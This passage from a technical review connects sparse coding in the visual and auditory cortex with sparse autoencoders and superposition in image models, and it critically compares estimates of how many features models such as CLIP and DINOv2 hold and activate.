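rate of change of aᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures how well φᵢ matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between φᵢ and φⱼ. The middle term subtracts what the other active functions already explain, so overlapping functions compete to describe the same part of the image. The second step changes each basis function slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over 100 patches. The algorithm also rescales the functions to keep the coefficients' variances equal. Without this rescaling, it could lower the penalty just by making the functions larger and the coefficients smaller.

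An SAE also uses a learned dictionary, but without this competition. Dropping the competition makes it much faster but less able to correct for interference on a particular input.

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 functions on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. They had filtered the photographs to even out the spectrum, because the strong low frequencies would otherwise have dominated the error. Most of the functions became small, oriented edge detectors at various scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as wide, while the receptive fields of simple cells are about twice as long as wide. The coefficients had a kurtosis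 of 20, compared with 7 for random functions, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance.

Principal components of the same kind of patches look nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells. They extend over the whole patch, and they look the same when the phases of the waves that make up the images are scrambled. The edge detectors must therefore come from structure beyond pairwise correlations. Olshausen and Field's result shows that sparsity and accuracy together are enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells, but other objectives might produce them too. They also left open whether the approach could explain how simple cells respond to direction of motion, or what neurons do at later stages.

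### Bigger dictionaries and grouped filters

A patch has 256 pixels, but the filtering leaves only about 100 independent dimensions, so 192 functions are nearly twice as many as needed. Olshausen and Field examined the consequences in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). When functions overlap and outnumber the dimensions, many combinations can rebuild the same patch, and the sparsity penalty picks one that uses few functions. Whether a unit responds then depends on which other functions are available, so its response is not simply a weighted sum of the pixels. They suggested that this could explain the mild nonlinearities of real simple cells.

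Larger dictionaries contain different kinds of functions, even when they are learned from the same images. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, compared dictionaries with 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 times as many functions as independent dimensions. In the smallest dictionary, nearly all the functions were edge detectors of one general type. In the tenfold dictionary with 1% of coefficients active, they had split into three families: long ridges, round blobs and gratings. The blobs may encode corners and the ends of lines. Increasing either the dictionary size or the sparsity caused the functions to split in this way.

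The 100 edge detectors and the 1,024 ridges, blobs and gratings are both good sparse descriptions of natural images, and nothing in the data makes either one the correct description. This early result is a reason for caution about reading an SAE's dictionary as a list of a network's features.

A fixed function also copes badly with movement. As an edge drifts across a patch, the coefficient of any one function rises and falls, although the edge is present throughout. Olshausen and colleagues therefore gave each feature a pair of functions, φᴿ and φᴵ, and wrote its contribution as

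σ (cos α · φᴿ + sin α · φᴵ)

The amplitude σ represents how strongly the feature is present, and the phase α represents where it is. The model learned 400 pairs of functions from nature films, with penalties for non-sparse amplitudes and for amplitudes that change quickly. The two functions in each pair became copies of the same edge detector, a quarter of a cycle apart, though the objective did not require this. A moving edge therefore produces a steady amplitude and a steadily changing phase.

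Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) had arrived at a similar grouping from still images, using a method called independent subspace analysis. It divides the filters into small groups and measures each group's activity by its energy, the sum of its filters' squared responses:

e = Σᵢ (wᵢ · x)²

Training made the energy of each group of filters sparse, rather than the individual filter responses. Filters in a group came to share an orientation, a scale and a rough position, but differed in phase. Shifting an edge slightly therefore changes which filters respond but has little effect on the group's energy. Complex cells, another type of V1 neuron, similarly respond to an edge of a given orientation largely regardless of its exact position.

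*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a precursor of interpretability methods that treat a feature as a block of directions rather than a single direction. If even an edge is better described by a plane than by a line, the claim that each feature has one direction looks doubtful for vision from the first stage onwards.

### Sparse codes for sound

Researchers have applied the same methods to sound. In *Efficient coding of natural sounds* (2002), Lewicki used independent component analysis, which learns filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Filters trained on animal calls resembled long pure waves, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies. Filters trained on environmental sounds, such as rustling leaves and snapping twigs, were brief and covered wider bands at higher frequencies. Only filters trained on a combination of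 the two had bandwidths that varied with frequency as they do in the auditory nerve.

The method required cutting the sound into blocks, so the same click would look different depending on where in a block it fell. Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, avoided this by letting each learned waveform φₘ start at any moment:

x(t) = Σ sₘᵢ φₘ(t − τₘᵢ) + error

Here sₘᵢ is the strength of the i-th use of waveform m and τₘᵢ is its starting time. The code is sparse because it uses few waveforms in any stretch of sound. Waveforms learned from natural sounds resembled the measured responses of auditory nerve fibres, and the code was more efficient than standard representations. Training on speech alone gave similar waveforms, and Smith and Lewicki suggested that speech may have adapted to what mammalian ears encode well.

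These results extend the evidence for sparse structure from images to sound, but they concern only raw waveforms, the ear and the auditory nerve. We can't infer from them how a network should represent words or melodies.

### Recordings from the cortex

The models predict that cortical neurons respond sparsely to natural input. Saving energy is another reason to expect sparse responses. The review *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) points out that a sparser code needs less total activity and so uses less of the brain's energy.

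Vinje and Gallant (2000) tested the prediction in V1 of awake macaques. They simulated natural viewing by showing patches cut from natural scenes along a path that an animal's gaze might take. The patches were one to four times as wide as a neuron's receptive field, the area where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire. As the patches grew, responses became sparser and pairs of neurons responded less similarly. Stimuli around the receptive field therefore suppress some responses, much as competition between basis functions does in the model.

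Studies with other methods have also found sparse activity. Kenichi Ohki's team imaged the visual cortex of mice and could decode single natural images from a surprisingly small number of highly active neurons, according to the team's research centre (IRCN, 2020). Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) recorded from the auditory cortex of awake rats, using a technique that finds neurons whether or not they are firing. Ordinary electrodes tend to miss silent cells, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. When the rats heard tones, sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds, typically fewer than 5% of neurons fired at more than 20 impulses per second at any instant.

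Any neuron with a high threshold is usually silent, so sparse activity does not show that the cortex is optimised for sparsity. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser argued that earlier measurements lacked a reference value. They compared responses to natural films in ferrets of different ages, and in rats that were awake or under different levels of anaesthesia. If the cortex learns a sparse code, responses should become sparser with visual experience, as they did during training in Olshausen and Field's model. If the circuits actively maintain the code, anaesthesia should make it less sparse. Instead, responses became less sparse with visual experience and more sparse under anaesthesia.

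This is a serious problem for the idea that V1 maximises sparseness, but less so for the idea that it balances sparseness against accuracy, because a mature, awake cortex might also represent images in more detail. However, the more freely that balance can shift, the less the theory predicts about any one measurement.

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. They showed each animal 2,800 natural images twice, which let them separate responses to the images from other activity. The variance of the n-th principal component of these responses fell roughly as 1/n. If that law held exactly for 2,800 components, the first ten would contain about a third of the variance and the first hundred about 61%, with the other 39% spread over the remaining 2,700. The law also held for images with a flattened spectrum, so it did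 not simply come from the 1/f² law of natural images.

Stringer and colleagues explained this spectrum by a limit on smooth codes. They proved that, for images that vary along d dimensions, the variance of the nth principal component must fall faster than n raised to the power −(1 + 2/d), or tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. For natural images, d is large and the limit is close to 1/n, so the mouse cortex seems to spread its variance over nearly as many dimensions as smoothness allows. Simpler sets of images produced steeper spectra, as the theory predicts.

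A fully decorrelated code would have a flat spectrum, so this result counts against the strictest version of efficient coding. It is weak evidence about whether the code is sparse, because rotating the population's responses leaves the spectrum unchanged but can turn a sparse code into a dense one.

### Expansion and compression

Superposition packs features into fewer dimensions than there are features. Sparse coding in V1 does the opposite, spreading its input over more neurons than there are incoming fibres, so it is not a biological example of superposition.

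The equation h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … describes both Olshausen and Field's model and the activations of a neural network. In their model, h is the image patch, the directions wᵢ are the basis functions, and each value fᵢ is the activity of one model neuron. In a network, h is the activation vector, and a value fᵢ need not be the activity of any single unit. A V1 neuron therefore corresponds to a latent of an SAE, and the input to V1 corresponds to the activations on which the SAE is trained. Sparse responses in V1 support one precondition for superposition, that each natural image can be described by a few active elements, but they are not evidence that V1 or an image model represents more features than it has neurons.

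The brain may still use superposition, in V1 or elsewhere. Many neurons in higher areas have mixed selectivity, which means they respond to combinations of unrelated variables, much as polysemantic neurons do. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing memory tasks and argued that nonlinear mixing increases the dimensionality of the population's responses, which is again a form of expansion.

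Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of superposition to recordings more directly. They searched image networks for directions that were easier to interpret than individual neurons, then did the same with three sets of visual responses from brains. The results were largely similar, and they suggested that the brain might use superposition. However, interpretable directions between neurons would also exist if a population only rotated perpendicular features, as in the 45-degree example. Decoding more features than there are neurons would be a stronger test, but this is very hard in a brain because recordings sample only some of the neurons in an area. A sample of 1,000 neurons may carry information about 5,000 features even if the whole area has a neuron for each feature.

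### Comparing brains with networks

If V1 neurons correspond to SAE latents, latents might match brain responses well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models and compared the latents with brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. The scans measure blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels. For each voxel, Mao and colleagues found the latent whose values across the photographs were most similar to the voxel's responses. The highest cosine similarity was 0.76, but the average over voxels was 0.24. Both signals had an average of zero, so a similarity of 0.24 means that the best latent accounts for about 6% of the variance in a typical voxel's responses.

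With more than 12,000 latents per layer in the larger models, some are likely to match brain areas well even if the latents have no special status. The latents that best matched areas selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food did respond to those categories. So the models contain information about these categories, but raw neurons or random directions might reveal it too. Mao and colleagues also compared the latents' values before the ReLU, so the comparison did not use the sparse code itself. Each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which makes scans a poor test of how sparsely individual neurons fire.

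Superposition could also distort the usual ways of comparing two systems. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied measures such as representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA computes how similar the responses to each pair of stimuli are within one system, does the same for the other system, and correlates the two sets of similarities. Suppose both systems represent the same n features with m neurons each, but with different directions, collected in matrices A and B. For independent features of equal variance, the RSA score is approximately

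Tr(AᵀA BᵀB) / √(Tr((AᵀA)²) · Tr((BᵀB)²))

The score depends only on the overlaps between the features' directions. If the directions are random and unrelated, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n) for m neurons and n shared features. For 1,000 shared features, that is 0.33 with 500 neurons and 0.09 with 100. In simulations, two systems with identical features sometimes scored lower than two that shared only some of their features but compressed them less.

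This affects claims about whether a network resembles a brain, because a low similarity score may mean that the two represent different things or that they represent the same things in different directions. Liu, Issa and colleagues trained SAEs on the simulated responses and found that comparing the SAEs' latents restored most of the lost similarity, provided there were enough neurons to recover the features.

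Their evidence from real models is weaker. For pairs of vision models, including DINO and CLIP, one model's SAE latents usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the two SAEs together, with a loss that penalized errors in reconstructing each model's activations from the other's latents, so part of the improvement may come from that training. There were also twice as many latents as activation dimensions, which gave the regression more predictors.

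They also did not test brain recordings. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) had reported that latents also predict visual brain responses better than a network's neurons do, though a larger set of nonlinear predictors could also improve prediction. The random directions in the theory may be unrealistic for brains as well. Liu, Issa and colleagues note that orientation-selective and face-selective cells recur across individuals and species, which suggests that some important features have dedicated neurons.

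### What the statistics predict for networks

Early layers of image models should contain sparse edge-like features but have little need to superpose them. Greyscale patches of 16 × 16 pixels have only about 100 independent dimensions after filtering, while a common size of vision transformer gives each such patch 768, enough to represent local structure several times over, even with colour. The need for superposition should increase in later layers, where objects, materials and scenes share the same 768 dimensions. Position and phase should also appear as planes or curves in the early layers, because they vary continuously and shifting an edge slightly does not create a new feature.

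The training objective should also matter. A network trained to reconstruct missing pixels benefits most from the coarse components, which contain most of the variance, and might represent them by projection. A classifier can discard much of that information, so it should rely more on sparse, higher-order structure. Comparing the two kinds of model on the same photographs would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the images.

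Audio networks trained on raw waveforms should learn long, narrowly tuned filters from animal calls, brief filters from environmental noise, and intermediate ones when the training data include both. Many audio networks instead receive a spectrogram, a chart of energy by time and frequency, so their first filtering stage is fixed rather than learned. Their features would have to reflect longer patterns, which the work on the auditory nerve does not cover.

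Feature use should be most uneven in text. If language features follow something like Zipf's law, a few will be active on a large share of tokens and very many will rarely be active. The common features are then worth nearly a dimension each, while the rare ones can share dimensions. Low-level image features should be used much more evenly. One could test this by ranking SAE latents by how often they fire and comparing the curves across layers and modalities, using dictionaries of the same relative size and L0. If the curves for image models became as steep as those for text only in late layers, that would suggest that the unevenness depends more on whether features represent edges or concepts than on whether the input is images or text.

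## How many features image models hold, and how many are active at once

These predictions depend on the assumption that image models represent more features than they have dimensions and use only a few of them on each input. Researchers have good evidence that image models' features do not correspond to single neurons. They know much less about how many features there are, and their figures for how many are active at once range from 8 per token to more than 100,000.

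### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues described superposition, has a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle, but some angles have no neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the latents with artificial curves of many angles and sizes. Some latents matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to angles that had no neuron.

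Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE rebuilt the neuron's activity mainly from three latents, one for each angle and one that responded to both. When Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty, the two single-angle latents grew stronger and the third grew weaker, so the third was probably an SAE error rather than a feature.

Gorton acknowledges that these are examples, not a systematic survey. They show that examining neurons one at a time misses features the network represents, but they don't show that a layer has more features than dimensions. The network could represent a curve at an in-between angle as a mixture of two neighbouring detectors, without using any extra dimensions.

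Gorton's results also make features harder to count. Many of InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches with different filter sizes. SAEs trained on a whole layer showed that many features spread over several branches, although Gorton had first assumed that each would stay within one. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the branch known for curves. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports examples of superposition across layers. Anyone who compares the number of features with the number of dimensions one branch or layer at a time may therefore count the same feature twice.

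### Suppressing interference

Instead of counting features, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, suppressed interference in small convolutional networks and measured how much accuracy they lost. They used the activation function

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Large values keep most of their size and small ones nearly vanish, so (4, 1) becomes about (3.8, 0.05). A network that relies on many small overlapping signals should suffer from this.

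Hollard and colleagues put building blocks from several architectures into a common framework and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with and without SoLU. Adding SoLU reduced accuracy by nearly 50% with blocks from MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but changed it by only about 1% with ConvNeXt's blocks. They conclude that the MobileNets, unlike ConvNeXt, depend on interference.

SoLU does more than remove interference, though, and the result depended heavily on the normalisation step, which rescales activations. Blocks from another architecture, MobileNeXt, lost 42% with batch normalisation but only 4% with layer normalisation, so a poor match between SoLU and batch normalisation could explain much of the loss. Hollard and colleagues also measured overlap directly, but between channels rather than features, and one feature may involve many channels. The experiment is at best indirect evidence that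 some small image networks use superposition, and it does not show how many features they hold.

### Attempts at a count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do propose a number. They train an SAE on a layer and compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

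If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6, so rarely used latents add little. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference, and treat a value above the actual number of neurons as a sign of superposition.

In a test on 100 toy networks that encoded 20 features in 5 neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' known weights. It can also indicate that a network has no superposition. In small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, F never exceeded the number of neurons, and the networks failed when compressed further.

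In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that 21,000 latents were active at some point, but F was only 5,600. Elsewhere their paper gives F as about 10,000 for the same layer, or 20 times the number of neurons. Either figure would mean superposition, but the gap between them supports the paper's advice to use F for comparisons and not as a literal count.

Bereska and colleagues report only comparisons for image networks. In ResNet-18, training on adversarially altered images cut F by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the late ones. These ratios don't show whether F ever exceeds the number of channels. F also depends on the SAE used to measure it. In a test on an artificial task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when the penalty was weak. An SAE that splits one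 feature into four equally active latents will also raise F, even if the network hasn't changed. The researchers leave vision transformers, the most common large image models, to future work.

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it isn't a count of a model's features either. Fel and colleagues gave DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, a dictionary of 32,000 entries for 768 dimensions, or about 42 entries per dimension. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 entries on a DINOv2 model of the same size and on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. On CLIP, with 32 active latents per token, a TopK SAE explained 93% of the variance with the smallest dictionary and 94% with the largest, so reconstruction quality gives little reason to prefer one size over another.

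Even a dictionary of the right size may contain the wrong entries. Choi and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 12,288 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time and all equally common. They paired each entry in a TopK SAE of the same size with a different true direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Random directions would average about 0.15.

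A better count would include only directions that reappear when training starts from different random weights. A direction counted as reappearing if its match in other runs had a similarity above 0.7. Of 12,288 directions in CLIP, Choi and colleagues' method found about 9,000 that met this threshold, and a standard ReLU SAE found about 4,000. Both numbers are well above CLIP's 768 dimensions, and they are some of the best evidence that an image model has more features than dimensions.

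The figure of 9,000 still isn't a definite count, because it grows with the size of the dictionary. A single "golden retriever" entry in Choi and colleagues' small dictionary corresponds to six entries in the large one, for properties such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Whether these are one feature or six depends on how a feature is defined. Neighbouring entries that cover a continuous property would also pass the test. Nobody has shown that one decoder can accurately read back all 9,000 values, as Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition requires.

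Not every latent has a clear meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs for CLIP with SAEs with random weights. At two of the four layers, many trained latents remained ambiguous, and they did not always differ sharply from the random ones.

### Five hundred latents per patch

The best-known figures on how many features are active at once come from *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source toolkit for studying image and video models. They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on every layer of CLIP-B/32, a version of CLIP that divides images into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. More than 500 latents were typically active on each patch. Published SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model with the same 768 dimensions, average only 12 to 74 active latents per token, at an explained variance that Joseph and colleagues describe as comparable.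 They also report that an existing SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, had 122,631 active latents on the summary token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. That SAE had still proved effective for altering generated images.

They suggest four explanations:

1. Images may contain more information per token than text, and may lack the power-law statistics of language.
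2. Patches may be too large a unit, since CLIP-B/32 has about 50 per image while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens.
3. Patches and the summary token may need different numbers of latents.
4. Researchers developed SAE training for language models, and it may work less well on images.

The second explanation can be checked by comparing the total number of active latents across a whole input. An image with 50 patches and 500 active latents per patch has 25,000 in total. A full GPT-2 context of 1,024 tokens, with 12 to 74 per token, has about 12,000 to 76,000. By this measure, images are no denser than text.

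But there is no obvious reason to compare a photograph with a full context, which is more than a page of writing. A caption of 20 tokens would have only 240 to 1,480 active latents, far fewer than the photograph it describes. The photograph's total also depends on the patch size. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, it would have 196 patches and, if L0 stayed at 500, a total of 98,000. These totals also count a latent once for every patch on which it is active, so a latent for blue sky that is active on 20 patches adds 20.

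Comparing single tokens avoids only some of these problems. A patch covers a fixed area whether it shows a face or a blank wall, whereas text tokens are common strings of characters. The number of active features also depends on how "active" is defined. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the SAEs of language models to interpret image models and considered only the most strongly activated features across layers. The average was about 5 per image for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA (another model trained without labels) and 9 for DINOv2.

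The token is still the more relevant unit for superposition, because features interfere when they share an activation vector. Joseph and colleagues arrive at about 25 features per patch by spreading an image's total over 1,024 imaginary tokens, but this does not reduce the interference within any real patch. Five hundred active features is a lot for one 768-dimensional vector. Once more than about 384 entries of a larger dictionary can be active, some combinations produce exactly the same vector, so no decoder could always tell which features were present. If CLIP really had 500 active features per patch, it would be a poor example of the sparse code that the superposition hypothesis describes.

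### Eight latents per token

Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 explains over 88% of the variance with 8 active entries per token, or about 2,100 across an image of 261 tokens. The number of active entries is a setting, but the explained variance is a measured result, and it shows that a few entries per token capture most of the variation.

The two studies differ in nearly everything that affects L0, as a comparison with other SAEs for models of the same width shows:

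| SAE | Model and tokens | Sparsity rule | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP-B/32 patches, 11 of 12 layers | L1 penalty | 758–1,008 | 99% |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP-B/32 patches, second-to-last layer | Stronger L1 penalty | 89 | 72% |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP-B/32 summary token, last layer | L1 penalty | 386 | 65% |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP-B/32 summary token, last layer | TopK | 64 | 84% |
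| Choi and colleagues | CLIP-B/16, all tokens | TopK | 32 | 93% |
| Choi and colleagues | DINOv2-B, all tokens | TopK | 32 | 96% |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2-B, all tokens | TopK over a batch | 8 | Over 88% |

The clearest comparison is on the summary token of CLIP-B/32, where the TopK SAE explained much more of the variance than the L1 SAE with a sixth as many active latents, at the same layer and dictionary size. The L1 penalty was so weak, at 10⁻⁸, that it did little to keep latents inactive. L0 also depended on the penalty for the patches, where it was 89 at the one layer whose penalty was more than 300 times as strong as any other's. An L0 in the hundreds may therefore reflect the training settings more than CLIP itself.

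In Choi and colleagues' smallest dictionary for CLIP, the TopK SAE explained 93% of the variance with 32 active latents, 94% with 64 and 96% with 128. A few latents explain most of the variance, but explaining the rest takes very many. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance will therefore look denser than one that explains 88%, even if both describe the same activations.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied the summary features of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet, varying the autoencoders' sparsity rule, penalty and dictionary size. They found a trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity consistent with the one in language models. This similarity in the general trend does not imply that the same number of features (L0) is active in both kinds of model.

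The missing variance may also matter little to the model. When Joseph and colleagues replaced the last layer's summary token with its TopK reconstruction, CLIP's classification loss fell slightly, from 6.762 to 6.758, although the reconstruction left out 16% of the variance. They suggest that SAEs may remove noise. The drop is small even for this narrow range of losses, since setting the activations to zero raises the loss only to 6.909. Still, the result suggests that some of the variance a dense SAE captures is not useful. However, Joseph and colleagues also report that latents in their TopK SAEs with 64 or 128 active entries still responded to several unrelated things, so good reconstruction at low L0 may not be enough to make latents interpretable.

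### Patches and summary tokens

The number of active features depends as much on the type of token as on the layer. In the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on all of CLIP's tokens together, L0 for the summary token rose from about 40 after the first layer to 1,189 after the last. The average over all tokens peaked at about 2,070 in the fifth layer and then fell to about 1,400. The summary token's rise makes sense because it starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network. Olson and colleagues found no information in DINOv2's summary token in the early layers.

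Besides patch tokens and a summary token, DINOv2 has register tokens, which correspond to no patch and can hold global information. Fel and colleagues checked where each dictionary entry was active over 1.4 million images. Only one entry was active exclusively on the summary token, but hundreds were active exclusively on the registers, including entries for lighting, motion blur and lens effects. A single average L0 for a vision transformer therefore covers tokens with different roles, and most language models have no close equivalent of a summary token or a register.

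### Features that are always active

Three of the 32,000 entries in Fel and colleagues' dictionary are active across the entire dataset, at fairly low strength. They encode whether a token lies towards the left, right or bottom of the image. If all three are active on every token, only about five of each token's eight active entries are left to encode the content of the image.

An always-active feature that shares dimensions with other features interferes with them on every input. But position needs only two dimensions, one horizontal and one vertical, and Fel and colleagues found that it occupies a roughly two-dimensional subspace near the end of the network. The SAE probably has separate entries for left and right because its latents cannot be negative, so it needs two opposite directions to cover one axis. DINOv2 thus seems to combine a small dense part with a much larger sparse one.

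Language models have dense latents too, and some of them also encode position. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found one latent that grew stronger later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, and another that grew stronger towards the beginning and was active on about 35%. The TopK rule probably kept both from being active more often. A third, active on about 30% of tokens, marked the first position, though some of its activations seemed unrelated to that position.

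Gao and colleagues also saw pairs of dense latents with nearly opposite directions, and suspected that the less active one only cancelled errors in the other. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that such pairs usually reflect something real. When they removed the subspace of the dense latents from a language model's activations and trained new SAEs, far fewer dense latents appeared. If dense latents were only a fault of training, new ones should have formed elsewhere. The dense latents tracked the structure of the text in the early layers, its meaning in the middle layers, and the model's output in the last layers. Dense latents are therefore not evidence that image models are fundamentally less sparse than language models.

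### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether images need more active features than text, one would have to match at least the following:

- the number of dimensions and the relative depth of the layer;
- the dictionary size, the sparsity rule and the number of training tokens;
- the type of token, with summary tokens, registers and the first token of a text kept separate;
- the reconstruction target, preferably by comparing whole curves of explained variance against L0;
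- the variety of the data, since a narrow set of photographs may need fewer features than text from the whole web.

Explained variance needs particular care because a few very large activations dominate the total variance in some language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats these activations as a source of error in such measurements. If one direction contains 80% of the variance and an SAE captures it perfectly, an explained variance of 92% means that the SAE captures only 60% of the rest. Removing the direction with the most variance before comparing models, or reporting its share of the variance, would expose the problem.

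Choi and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison between image and text models, although their aim was to make dictionaries more consistent between training runs. They studied CLIP-B/16, DINOv2-B, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which all have 768 dimensions, using the same dictionary sizes and target L0 values. Their method replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, much as Olshausen and Field did, and then refits the active values without the sparsity penalty. With 12,288 entries and this refitting step, it explained 92% of the variance on both CLIP, with 116 active entries, and Pythia, with 108.

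The training method mattered much more than the kind of data. Without refitting, the explained variance on Pythia was only 69% at almost the same L0, and most of the dictionary was dead. Much of the gap between 500 latents per patch and 12 to 74 per text token therefore probably comes from how researchers trained the SAEs.

The image and language models are still not fully matched in this comparison. For the image models, Choi and colleagues used the second-to-last layer and trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For the language models, they used layer 9 and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. They also included the summary token with the image patches and did not correct the explained variance for unusually large activations. One could fix all of this with existing models by repeating the comparison at several depths and plotting a separate curve for each type of token.

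## Whether image features are single directions

Counting latents is a good way to count features only if each feature has a single direction and the directions of different features are nearly perpendicular. Both assumptions look doubtful for image models, but most of the evidence comes from learned dictionaries, whose geometry depends on how the dictionary was trained as well as on the network.

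### How the directions in DINOv2 are arranged

Fel and colleagues compared their dictionary of 32,000 DINOv2 directions with random directions and with a set optimised to overlap as little as possible. The dictionary's directions started out random and became more alike during training. If DINOv2 kept its features as far apart as possible, they should have moved towards the optimised set instead. Most pairs still overlap only slightly, but a noticeable minority of directions form tight clusters.

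The directions also crowd into part of the space. The dictionary's singular values, which measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes, fall off faster than those of random directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that this happens because activations vary more along some axes than others, and an SAE reduces its error most by putting more entries along the axes with more variation. The crowding also reflects what the features are useful for. The 100 entries that matter most for estimating depth are more alike than 100 random entries, and the same is true for classifying images and dividing them into regions. The 50 entries that matter most for dividing images into regions all respond along the outlines of objects.

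Some pairs of entries point in almost opposite directions, so the dictionary's coherence is close to its maximum of 1. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks also produced opposite pairs, but of unrelated features. In DINOv2, many of the pairs are opposites in meaning, such as white and black shirts. Like the position entries for left and right, such a pair may be the two ends of a single feature. Vertical and horizontal lines are another of the pairs, and they would also be opposite each other on a circle of line orientations, because a line looks the same after half a turn.

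Part of this geometry may come from the method. To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of 128,000 cluster centres that summarised the real activations. If the activations are clustered and uneven, their averages will tend to be too. Random averages of the same centres would be a fairer baseline than random directions.

Co-occurrence does not explain the clusters well. In Prieto and colleagues' word networks, constructive interference drew together words that occur together. In DINOv2's dictionary, how often two entries are active together correlates at only 0.28 with how similar their directions are, so one accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other. Fel and colleagues note that even this weak correlation may be a by-product of linear reconstruction, which favours a positive relation. But sparsity discourages using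 two similar directions at once, since either alone can reconstruct most of what both would. The weak correlation is therefore better evidence about the SAE's latents than about whether co-occurrence shaped the network's own features.

### Smooth patch maps

Fel and colleagues examined the activations without a dictionary. They found the three directions along which the activations of all the patches in one image vary most, and displayed each patch's position along these as amounts of red, green and blue. The colours change gradually within an object and more abruptly at its edges.

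Removing position information leaves the maps smooth, which suggests that they show more than where each patch is. DINOv2 does represent position, most precisely in its early layers, but position lines up mainly with the third to fifth components of a typical image.

This rules out position as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that features are curved. Neighbouring patches usually show similar things, so a few ordinary directions whose strengths change gradually across the image would also give a smooth map. The maps are better evidence that the patches of any one image occupy few dimensions.

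### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative to the linear representation hypothesis, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. Its main motivation is the way attention works in a transformer:

1. An attention head gives every token in the image a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
2. The head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors (vectors that the head computes from each token), using these weights. An average always lies inside the region that the vectors enclose. For three vectors, that region is a triangle.
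3. The layer passes each head's output through a linear map. This can stretch or turn the triangle, but a point halfway between two corners stays halfway between them.
4. The layer adds the outputs of its heads. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives a new region, their Minkowski sum. A triangle plus a line segment that sticks out of its plane gives a prism.

According to the hypothesis, whole activations have this form. The network has a large set of landmark points, or archetypes, divided into groups. An activation uses a few of the groups, S, and takes a weighted average within each:

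x = Σ_{g∈S} Σⱼ z_{gj} a_{gj}, where every z_{gj} ≥ 0 and Σⱼ z_{gj} = 1 for each group g

Here a_{gj} is the j-th landmark of group g. A patch of a rabbit's fur might be close to "rabbit" in a group of animals, "brown" in a group of colours and "fluffy" in a group of textures. Each feature is a point that an activation can at most reach, whereas under the linear hypothesis a feature is a direction and can grow without limit.

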